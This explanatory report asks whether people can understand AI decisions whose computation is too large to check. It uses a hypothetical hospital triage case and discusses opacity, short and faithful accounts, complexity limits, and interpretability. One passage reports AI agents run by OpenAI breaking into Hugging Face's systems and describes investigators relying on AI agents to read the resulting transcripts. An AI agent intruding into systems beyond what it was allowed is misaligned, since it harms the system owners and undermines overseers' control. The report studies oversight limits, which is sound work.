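# Whether humans can understand AI decisions whose computation is too large to check

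## The problem: a decision shown in full that no one has time to read

AI systems now rank loan applicants, read scans, write software and advise hospitals on which patients to treat first. Developers build such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good enough, so nobody lays out in advance the calculation behind each answer. Critics often ask owners to disclose the data, the numbers and the steps. Even then, people might be unable to work through all of it before the decision takes effect, or to tell afterwards why the system decided as it did. Philosophers of science have debated this problem since the early 2000s, at first about computer simulations of things like the climate. Computer scientists now work on it under the names of interpretability and explainable AI.

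In a hypothetical hospital, 60 patients need intensive-care beds but only 40 are free, and an AI system must allot the beds within a minute. The hospital logs everything that goes into the decision and every step of the computation, including the patients' files and the system's internal numbers, and anyone may open the log. This report calls that log the *full record*.

Suppose the system is a language model, a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. The model has 100 billion active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers used to produce each token. By a common rule of thumb, it performs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it names the 40 patients, it performs 2 × 100 billion × 10,000, or 2 × 10¹⁵, operations. A person who went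 through these at one per second, without sleep, would need about 63 million years. The true count is higher, because the rule leaves out some of the work, such as taking in the 60 files.

The model's written reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, is much smaller. It is about 7,500 words long and takes half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

### Two gaps of very different size

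Neither the text nor the computation can be read within a one-minute deadline. The text would take 30 minutes to read, and the computation would take more than 30 trillion minutes.

The hospital could split the text among thirty doctors, at half a page each. The staff could also ask for a summary or a later deadline, or read the whole text that evening and object in the morning. None of these methods would work for the computation. If all eight billion people alive shared the work and each did one operation a second, they would finish in about three days. Each person would have seen 250,000 multiplications and additions and would still not know who got a bed. A public inquiry with ten years and a large staff would be hardly more able to check the computation than the doctor with one minute.

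Reading the text can stand in for following the computation only if the text describes what actually produced the decision, and a model can write reasoning that sounds right but doesn't. More time, more readers or less text will make it possible to read everything the model wrote. But to deal with the computation, people need some other description of it or a way to trust the result without following it.

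### Humphreys's definition, and the computation slowed down

The larger gap is usually called *epistemic opacity*, a term from the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Roughly, these are the elements that matter for knowing whether to trust the result. He used a stronger term, *essential opacity*, for cases where the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements.

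Whether a process is opaque in this sense depends on who is examining it and when. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) puts more weight on time in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, where a process is opaque if the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time to act on them. By this definition, the chain of thought is opaque to the doctor on duty but not to an ethics committee that meets a week later, while the 2 × 10¹⁵ operations are opaque to both.

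One weakness of the definition is that Humphreys does not specify how finely to divide a process into elements. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, presents this as a dilemma. If the elements are single additions, it is doubtful that each one affects whether anyone should trust the result. If they are large stretches of the computation, there are few enough to know, and the process is no longer opaque. In the hospital case, the elements could be the 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, the 10,000 tokens, or the 60 verdicts, one per patient. A person can read all the verdicts in a minute.

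In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys also considered computationally irreducible processes, whose results can be reached only by going through the steps. He wrote that if such a process were slowed down until a human could examine each step, it "would become epistemically transparent". Kathleen Creel quotes and disputes this passage in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. If he is right, the opacity comes from the need for speed. People run computations faster than they can follow because they want the answers in time to use them, and with unlimited patience the opacity would disappear.

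Creel thinks people can't follow some programs because of their length, not their speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the log. Stepping through a long enough program by hand would take more than a lifetime, however slowly the machine ran. By the 2009 paper, Humphreys himself had come to dismiss the idea that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. He called it a "philosophical fantasy" and insisted that philosophers attend to what is possible in practice.

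Grant the lifetimes anyway. Would a reader who had followed every step know why these 40 patients got the beds?

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the vast number of computations in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not grasp how they connect. She knows that a certain variable stood above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she need not know that the earlier value, together with the values of two other variables, is the reason for the later one. Nor can she necessarily tell what would have happened if something had been different. Put Susan in the hospital at the end of her 63 million years. She can confirm that every multiplication was correct. If a daughter asks whether her father would have got a bed at 50 instead of 70, Susan has to start again from the top. (The machine could rerun the case with the new age in a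 minute. That would answer the daughter's question and leave Susan with a second result she cannot explain.)

Humphreys's own paper gives a reason to doubt that slowing a computation down would let people understand it. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no idea how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

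A chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 illustrates the same point with smaller numbers. It played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. According to *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985), Thompson lacked a complete set of rules for this ending, so he had the machine work backwards through all four million possible positions and store a move for each in a table. At one entry a second, a person could read the table in 46 days without sleep, or in six to seven months of office hours. The reader would then have four million good moves, but the only reason for each would be that an exhaustive search had picked it. Nobody could use the table to play an ending with different pieces.

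So Humphreys's claim holds if transparency means being able to verify the calculation, since slowing it down would let someone follow and check every step. But hardly anyone in the hospital doubts the multiplications. The daughter wants to know what counted against her father and what would have changed the outcome, and she wouldn't learn that by following 63 million years of arithmetic. Beisbart therefore proposes measuring opacity by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why an outcome arises. By that measure, opacity comes in degrees, and extra time alone may not reduce it.

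### What a full record makes visible

People who complain of "black boxes" often mean that a company keeps its method secret, or that its published method is too technical for readers without the right training. Disclosure can remedy the secrecy, and education or a hired expert can remedy the lack of training. Creel sets both problems aside to study the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Creel borrows a description of this opacity from Jenna Burrell (2016), who traced it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". In the hospital, the log is public and its reader may be the engineer who built the system, so only Burrell's mismatch remains.

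Creel then splits transparency into three kinds, according to what a person knows.

| Kind of transparency | What the person knows | Creel's example of trouble without it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the system carries out: the general rule that turns inputs into outputs | Climate models full of local patches that make the program work for no theoretical reason |
| Structural | How the code brings that algorithm about | Two standard cosmology packages with coding errors that nobody noticed until scientists compared their results |
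| Run | What happened in one particular run, on its actual hardware and data | Cosmic rays that flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes |

Having one of these kinds of transparency does not guarantee having another. The hospital's log gives as much run transparency as possible. It also gives limited structural transparency, since anyone can trace which number feeds into which. Creel discusses the same situation on a smaller scale. Given a neural network's weights and an input image, a person could trace how each of the network's thousands of units responds and so predict the answer. The person would still not know why the network classifies images successfully, or how much each unit contributed. The log lacks functional transparency because nobody has the rule that training produced in a form a person can state.

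Zachary Lipton (2016), whom Creel also discusses, offered a more practical test. He called a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The time limit rules out Susan. But if reasonable time means the hospital's one minute for 60 patients, there is time for only one operation per patient, so even a paper scorecard that adds up four numbers for each patient fails the test.

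Yet no one would call the scorecard opaque, because the staff learned the rule before the patients arrived, argued about it in a meeting, and can try it on any patient they make up. Creel similarly argues, against both Lipton and Humphreys, that stepping from one input to one output does not make a whole model transparent, since that path might be an easy one, such as one that ends at once in an error message. When a decision has a deadline, people who already know the rule do not need to follow the computation as it runs. If people cannot learn the rule, extra time only lets them follow more of the arithmetic.

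Some philosophers think the concern about machines is misplaced, because a triage doctor cannot list the steps in her own brain either. Schliesser partly agrees. He holds that relying on a language model is opaque in the same way as relying on a human expert, and that managing this kind of ignorance with audits, specialists and courts has been part of governing since the eighteenth century. He is concerned about what happens after a failure. Investigators learn from air crashes because aircraft carry recorders and engineers can reason back from the wreckage to the cause. With a language model, they may establish how its output contributed to a disaster but remain unsure which instructions or internal states produced that output. He points out that language models have no equivalent of the aircraft's recorder. The hospital is assumed to have one, but its recording would take 63 million years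 to play back.

### Three records and how people read them

We can learn from several institutions that have had to handle records too large to read in the time available, although no institution keeps a log like the hospital's and tries to read it operation by operation.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour, in a market where computer programs placed a large share of the orders. The two federal regulators for securities and futures published their joint reconstruction of this "flash crash" at the end of September, nearly five months later. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, whom the regulators had not named, with contributing to the fall. The parallel with the hospital is loose, because many exchanges and firms held pieces of the record and the regulators spent part of the five months collecting them. Still,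 each event in the record was simple, an order with a time and a price, and explaining the crash took thousands of times longer than the crash itself.

Software firms provide better numbers, because at many of them programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues read, comment on and approve before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

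Human reviewers did not read twice as much, and the share of changes that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers did more of the work instead, and their coverage rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

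After the announcement, the median AI-written change at this company was 66 lines long. Any engineer there could understand a change of that length, so the shortfall came entirely from the volume of changes and the limited time and attention available to read them. It did no visible damage during the period, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss defects that take longer to cause problems, and the evidence comes from a single firm that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its AI spending.

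*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations, where human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines for every type of change. People also reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. At the single company, however, He and colleagues found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month, so the decline there looks more like overload than leniency towards machines. For popular public projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) had no recorded review, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a record.

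The largest of these records comes from an investigation of AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had been running the agents, and had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, often many millions of tokens each. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would total about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. OpenAI eventually let the investigators put 400 million tokens a minute through its models, enough to process a billion words in under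 four minutes.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and were hard to spot-check, because both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were often difficult to interpret. One automated sweep missed several known instances of what it was meant to find. Delegating gets the transcripts read, but people must then trust a summary from another system whose own computation they are just as unable to read.

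### From the record to agreement

The three investigators took away a *short account*, a description of why something came out as it did that is small enough for a person to take in. For the hospital, it might be a single sentence, "The system put the patients with the best chance of survival first." How short an account can get before it becomes false is a separate problem. A short account can also be easy to understand but wrong about the machine. It is *faithful* only if it describes what actually produced the decision. The sentence about survival could match 38 of the 40 choices even if the system based them on something else, such as the order in which the patients' files arrived.

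A hospital might give up on accounts and ask instead for a *check*, a procedure that gives good grounds to believe a result is correct, whether or not anyone understands it. A clerk can confirm within a minute that the bed list has 40 names, all belonging to patients who were waiting. Comparing the system's survival forecasts with what happened to earlier patients takes longer but doesn't require understanding the model. It is much harder to check whether the list is the right one, partly because people disagree about what would make it right.

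*Comprehension* takes more than having a correct explanation. Beisbart takes his standard from the philosopher Alison Hills (2016), who holds that a person understands why something is so if they have certain abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving it in their own words, and drawing the right conclusion when the reasons change a little. The last is the hardest. Unlike a doctor who has only memorised the sentence about survival, one who comprehends the allocation can tell roughly what the system would do with a sixty-first patient and which fact about that patient would be decisive.

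The same doctor may understand the decision completely and still reject it. Suppose she knows that the system favours younger patients because they have more years to gain, and she can predict its choices, but she thinks the system is unjust to the old. *Agreement* would mean accepting that the reasons are good. Her colleague signs the list without misgivings because the system has done well before and the hospital's board chose it. This is *deference*, accepting a judgement because of who or what made it. Ordinarily his signature looks the same as that of a doctor who agrees. But if a second system produced a different 40 names, he would have no reasons of his own for choosing between the lists.

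## How far a long computation can be shortened without falsifying it

The hospital's log can be shortened a great deal without losing or falsifying anything. Suppose the log records a 16-bit number for each of the 2 × 10¹⁵ operations (a bit is a single 0 or 1), for a total of 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits. An engineer who kept only the patients' files, the model's 100 billion parameters and the seed for any random numbers could rerun the model and recover the whole log. The parameters take up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, so this shortens the log by a factor of about 20,000.

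*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates that a person reading day and night would take in about four billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the system's parameters would take 400 years, and staff on the ward need something closer to a page. Whether a page can be true depends on whether it has to describe everything the system would ever do or only why it refused one man a bed.

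### The shortest program

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure of how far an output can be shortened. Its *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In Suzuki and Wang's example, a one-line loop prints "01" a million times, producing two million characters. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, and the best anyone can do is write a program that contains the whole record and prints it.

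The choice of programming language matters little, because translating a program from one language to another adds at most the fixed length of the translator. A more serious difficulty is that no method can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every output. Trying all the shorter programs in turn doesn't work, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Finding a short program therefore proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is high.

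A counting argument shows that few outputs have short programs. There are 2ⁿ possible outputs of *n* bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, and each program yields at most one output. So fewer than one output in 2ᶜ has a program that saves more than *c* bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20, which is less than three letters of text.

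Low complexity does not make a thing easy to understand. A short program can generate Thompson's chess table using only the rules of chess and a backward search, but the table contains no reasons for its moves.

### Three rules on 21 facts

A much simpler system, without the 40-bed limit, could use 21 yes/no facts about a patient to decide whether to give them a bed. These facts have 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible combinations, so a table with a one-bit answer for each would describe the system completely in about 2.1 million bits.

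One kind of short account is a rule that replaces the whole table. Another is a *sufficient reason* for a single decision, a set of facts that fixes the answer whatever the other facts are. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) give the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts guarantee rejection whatever else is true of the paper. A short account of one kind can exist without a short account of the other.

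Suppose the system goes by majority and gives a bed to anyone with at least 11 yeses. The rule fits in a sentence. The daughter's father has eight yeses and 13 noes, so he is refused, and any 11 of his noes settle the matter. The other ten facts went into the count, but leaving them out makes the account no less true. (There are 78 ways to pick 11 noes out of 13, so he has 78 equally short sufficient reasons and none of them is *the* reason.)

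Now suppose the system gives a bed to anyone whose number of yeses is odd. This rule, called parity, is even shorter. But even for someone who knows the rule, a sufficient reason for any decision must include all 21 facts about the patient, because a single unknown fact could make the number either odd or even.

For a third rule, toss a coin for each of the 2,097,152 combinations and write down the results. By the counting argument, this table almost certainly has no description that is noticeably shorter. How many facts settle one patient's case? Fix *k* of his facts and let the others vary. There are 2²¹⁻ᵏ combinations, and one of them is his own. The remaining 2²¹⁻ᵏ − 1 must all have the same answer as his, and each does so with probability one half. Multiplying by the number of ways to choose *k* facts out of 21 gives the expected number of sets that settle the case:

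| Facts fixed | Ways to choose them | Other combinations that must agree | Expected number of sets that settle the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 19 | 210 | 3 | 26.3 |
| 18 | 1,330 | 7 | 10.4 |
| 17 | 5,985 | 15 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 20,349 | 31 | 0.00001 |

A typical patient therefore has several sufficient reasons that use 18 of the 21 facts in his file. More than four in five patients have none that use only 17, so the smallest sufficient reason is usually hardly shorter than the file.

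A rule with no short description can still give many people short reasons. Suppose the system refuses every patient with a yes for the first fact and decides the other patients by coin toss. The table of coin tosses still takes more than a million bits, but half of all patients now have a sufficient reason only one fact long. So a hospital may be able to give a particular family a short, complete and true reason even if it cannot state its system's rule, and publishing a one-line rule does not guarantee that it can give one.

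### Finding the shortest reason

A decision may have a short reason that no one can find in time. Barceló and colleagues studied how the work of finding the smallest sufficient reason grows with model size for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs.

The perceptron is the easiest case. It adds up weighted inputs and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. Majority is a perceptron with equal weights. You can find the smallest reason for an answer if you rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards it, then take them from the top until the rest could no longer reverse it. The number of steps grows as a fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists consider manageable.

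Finding the smallest reason for a decision is *NP-complete* for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. A proposed reason is quick to test, but every known method of finding the smallest one requires a search that grows exponentially in the worst cases. The problem is harder for neural networks, because even testing a proposed reason can require a search through every combination of the remaining facts. Finding the smallest reason nests that search inside another, and problems of this kind belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ.

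The simplest method is to try every combination. Each fact is either fixed, free and set to yes, or free and set to no, so 21 facts require 3²¹ runs of the system, or about ten billion. At a million runs a second, that takes about three hours. With 200 facts, the number of runs has 96 digits.

A hospital could accept a reason that may not be the smallest by dropping facts one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still determine the decision, until no more can be dropped. This is fast for a decision tree because each test is quick. A neural network also needs only one test per fact, but each test may require the exhaustive search again.

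These theorems rest on the standard but unproven belief that the classes of problem thought to be harder really are harder. They also concern worst cases, and a network that a hospital uses may be far easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues ask for finer measures of how hard a model is to interpret in practice, and they don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. It would be an odd definition for parity, because the smallest reason for a parity decision is always the whole file, and nobody needs a computer to find it.

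### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang, in their paper of May 2026, drop the restriction to particular kinds of model. They prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet four conditions together:

- the task is complex;
- the system performs well;
- the explanation is completely faithful;
- the explanation is short enough for a person to interpret.

Each condition has a precise stand-in. A task is complex if, on average, even the shortest program that turns an input into the right output is long. Performance is the probability that the system gives to the right output. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can recover from it all the system's output probabilities, as exactly as anyone likes. And since nobody has a formula for being interpretable, Suzuki and Wang use length, on the ground that a text too long to read cannot be interpretable.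 Leaving out small correction terms, their inequality for an input *x* with the right output *y* is

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of the explanation ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

Here *Q* is the probability that the system gives to *y*, and *C* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can reconstruct the system's probabilities and use them to write the right output, *y*, in a code that gives likelier outputs shorter names. The name for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q* bits. The explanation and the name together make up a program for *y*, so their combined length must be at least *C* bits. If the right answer needs 10,000 bits and the system gives it a probability of one half, the name takes one bit and the explanation has to supply nearly all the rest.

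This rules out very little for a single allotment at the hospital. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output itself, because a program can always just print it. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 40 patients out of 60, so 52 bits, or about seven letters, are enough to identify any list. The theorem therefore allows an explanation that short. If the system always gives the same answer to the same files, even the finished list of names counts as a completely faithful explanation of that run, because the system's output probabilities follow from it. But a patient's daughter could learn from the list only that her father was refused, not why.

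The inequality matters more for systems that write long texts, and for a single explanation that has to cover every possible input. It does not account for running time, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They conclude that people should stop asking for complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. That advice is sensible even for the bed list, where their theorem hardly applies.

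### Computations without a shortcut

*Computational irreducibility*, the idea behind the irreducible processes that Humphreys discussed, concerns running time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term in the 1980s and made it a theme of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. A computation is irreducible if no other method reaches its result in far fewer steps. Adding up the numbers from one to a million one at a time takes a million steps, but this computation is reducible because a formula gives the same sum by multiplying 500,000 by 1,000,001.

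Wolfram's favourite example is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts from a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and each new row follows from the one above. If a cell's left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. If the left neighbour is white, it turns black when at least one of the other two is black. The rule fits in two sentences, so the pattern has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. Yet the column below the first black cell looks random, and there is no known formula for its millionth entry. Wolfram conjectures that no real shortcut exists. Nobody has proved this, or shown that the networks in use today are irreducible.

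If the hospital's model were irreducible, nobody could reliably predict which 40 patients it would choose without doing about as much computing as the model does. Rough predictions might still work, just as a thermometer can measure the temperature of Weinberg's glass of water without tracking individual molecules. Wolfram also accepts that irreducible systems contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where some feature of the behaviour follows a simple law.

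The result of a long computation can also have a short explanation. A computer that tests divisors one by one needs 96 attempts to discover that 9,991 is not prime, but the explanation is only that 97 × 103 = 9,991. Irreducibility limits how early people can know a result, which matters a lot if they have one minute, but it doesn't mean that the explanation will be long once they have the result.

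### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws the boldest conclusion from results of this kind in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He claims that some decisions made by advanced AI will be *unexplainable*, meaning that no explanation of them is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that some will be *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them.

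Yampolskiy illustrates the first claim with a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the top one or two facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the others contributed too and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy generalises with the counting argument. An explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is a form of lossless compression, and some strings of bits cannot be compressed. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but then it would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

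The lender example depends on the unstated assumption that the omitted facts could have changed the decision. If the network refuses everyone who went bankrupt last month, the bankruptcy is a complete and exact reason for refusing a bankrupt applicant, even though 99 other numbers also passed through the network. The same is true of the father with 13 noes. Leaving facts out makes an account false only when those facts could have changed the result. Yampolskiy is right about parity, where they always could. He would need to show that the decisions of advanced AI are more like parity than like majority. The counting argument cannot show this because it proves only that incompressible strings exist, and the same proof applies to photographs, which people compress every day.

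Yampolskiy's second claim relies partly on comparisons. In one, parents tell a five-year-old a simplified story about where babies come from, and a superintelligent system would be further above adults than adults are above children. He also suggests that a concept which required an IQ of 250 would be out of everyone's reach, since nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how difficult a concept is. Yampolskiy also cites a measure of his own, the minimum intelligence needed to understand or develop an algorithm. He says this minimum could be higher than the IQ of the smartest human, but that possibility doesn't establish that it is higher for any particular decision. He grants that people might in theory follow such explanations if they had unlimited time, so the limit he has in mind is practical. An explanation's initial length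 is a poor guide to that limit, since the computer-checked proof of 17 million lines later became shorter.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved within a given system of axioms. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But he adds that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions mean, which removes most of the argument's force. The hospital's list is the result of a finite computation, and the log is a line-by-line proof that these files lead to these names, though it is far too long to read. Proving that these were the *right* 40 patients is difficult even before Gödel's theorem becomes relevant, because there is no agreed formal statement of what makes an allotment right.

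### Trained systems and the questions people ask

Nearly all possible rules are as patternless as the one made by tossing coins, but nobody trains a system to follow a rule like that. Someone who had seen a million entries of the random table would know nothing about the other million, so a system that does well on new patients must have learned some regularity that they share with the old ones. The model's size is further evidence of a pattern. With 41 or more yes/no facts, a complete table of answers has more entries than the hospital's model has bits, so the model belongs to the tiny minority of rules that can be described in a form much shorter than their table.

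But the description is still 1.6 × 10¹² bits long. Nobody knows how much further it could shrink, and that may not change, because there is no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it can't shrink very far for language, because programs wrote poor text until they became enormous. For triage, the answer would depend partly on whether moral judgement follows a short pattern, which is more a question about ethics than about computers.

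A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of facts, including ones that never occur, such as a two-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. Reasons can also become much shorter if they only have to hold for patients who could exist. In the parity example, suppose that ten of the 21 facts always agree with ten others, as "over 65" might agree with "draws a pension". Each pair then adds either zero or two to the number of yeses, so the one remaining fact determines whether the number is odd.

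Most people don't ask for the whole rule or for everything that fixed a result. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed social science research on explanation, found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The daughter, for example, asks what would have had to be different for her father to get a bed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set of facts a *contrastive reason* if changing them changes the outcome. *Hard to Explain* (2024) explains that a set of facts is sufficient for a decision exactly when no change to the other facts would reverse it, which means that those other facts contain no contrastive reason.

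Contrastive reasons can be very short even when sufficient reasons are long. Under the majority rule, the father needed three more yeses. Under parity, any single change would have got him a bed. Under the random rule, reversing each of his 21 facts on its own has an even chance of getting him a bed, so on average ten or eleven of them would work, and only about one patient in two million has none that would. Contrastive reasons may also be easier to find. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change takes a manageable amount of work for both decision trees and perceptrons. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which is hard but probably easier than Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

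So this reply to the impossibility results succeeds, but a short, true answer may not help anyone understand the system. Even if the system tosses coins, the daughter can be told truthfully that her father would have been given a bed if diabetes had been marked no instead of yes. She'd be wrong to conclude that diabetes generally makes patients less likely to get a bed, because the same change might do nothing for the next patient or have the opposite effect. A contrastive reason helps someone understand a system only if the same fact has much the same effect for other patients, and that again requires a rule with some pattern.

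### Accounts with a stated error

Yampolskiy's definitions and Suzuki and Wang's theorem both require complete accuracy. Doctors, engineers and weather forecasters work with approximations all the time, and an approximate account need not mislead if it includes the size of its error.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an account as a simpler program that stands in for the system, and studies how small its error can be at each length. Its central theorem is that an account significantly shorter than the system's own shortest program must differ from the system on at least one input. This is true almost by definition, since an account that always agreed with the system would itself be a program for it. The theorem doesn't determine how many inputs the account gets wrong, which could be as few as one patient in two million.

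A short account of a rule without any pattern, though, is nearly worthless. Rao's counting method supports the claim that any description less than about 18 per cent as long as a random table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao makes this claim for any description even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, because someone could store three quarters of the table, answer no to everything else, and be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. The same method implies that a page of 2,000 characters can match a typical random rule that depends on 21 facts in at most about 55 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

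Rao also considers smooth systems, in which a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output. One can divide the range of each input into ten steps and store one answer for every cell of the resulting grid. Two inputs need 100 cells, and 21 inputs need 10²¹. This count again applies to the difficult cases. A scorecard that adds up 21 weighted measurements is also smooth, but its 21 weights describe it exactly. Accounts can also be shorter if they only have to cover patients similar to one particular patient, and for patients very similar to the father, the word "refused" is a complete account.

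An explanation can be shorter if it tolerates a small chance of error. Under the majority rule, the doctor must mention 11 noes among the father's 21 facts to guarantee a refusal. If the doctor mentions only seven, and the other 14 facts are equally likely to be yes or no, the father would still be refused in 97 per cent of the possible combinations. Under the parity rule, even 20 known facts leave the chance of refusal at exactly 50 per cent. Barceló and colleagues prove that calculating such percentages exactly is extremely hard for neural networks, and even for perceptrons, but estimating them takes much less computation. A hospital could fill in the missing facts at random a thousand times, run the system on each version, and get within about three percentage points of the exact figure.

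Such a percentage is an average, and Rao distinguishes an account's average error from its worst error. The account "The system put the patients with the best chance of survival first" might be right about 95 of every 100 patients over a year. If the other five are all on dialysis, it could be wrong about every dialysis patient the hospital admits. A patient on dialysis learns very little from the 95 per cent figure and needs to know the error for patients like him.

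## Reading a short account from the model's internal activity

Researchers in the field of *mechanistic interpretability* try to get a short, faithful account by studying the numbers inside the model as it runs. They try to match patterns in those numbers to concepts that people know, then trace how one pattern leads to the next. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

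A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. Attention updates the list by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons update it by transforming the information at that token. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and outputs one number, called its activation.

### Why single neurons rarely match single concepts

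A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so looking for the neuron for "elderly" and the neuron for "diabetic" mostly fails. One likely cause, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example. Suppose "elderly" sets the pair to (1, 0), "diabetic" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "smoker" to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two, so neither neuron stands for a single concept. The test for "smoker" multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the smoker pair and adds the results. A patient who smokes but is neither elderly nor diabetic scores 1 for "smoker" and −0.5 for each of the others. But a patient with all three traits sets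 the pair to (0, 0), the same as a patient with none. The scheme works only when few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case at any one token.

Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that they can match to a concept. They train a second network to rebuild the neurons' output from a much larger set of features, and penalise it for using many at once. Ameisen and colleagues trained such a network with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. On average, 235 of them were active at each token, fewer than one in 100,000.

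The rebuilt activity is only approximate, with an average error of about 22 per cent for Haiku. In a smaller research model, the researchers replaced the neurons with the features and checked whether the most likely next token was the same as in the original model. They left out the easiest prompts, and the two versions agreed on half of those they tested.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Haiku might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have used a direct association learned from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out which, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the active features and how much each one contributes to the others and to a single output token.

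The researchers first replace the model's neurons with the features. Wherever the two differ, they add an error term to make up the difference, and they copy the attention pattern from the model's original run on the prompt. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the model's output for that prompt. The match isn't evidence that the features work as the neurons do, because the corrections guarantee it.

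Researchers then calculate how much one feature contributes to another by multiplying the first feature's activity by the weight of the connection between them. To use invented numbers, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature. The total input to the "Texas" feature is the sum of all such contributions, some of which are negative.

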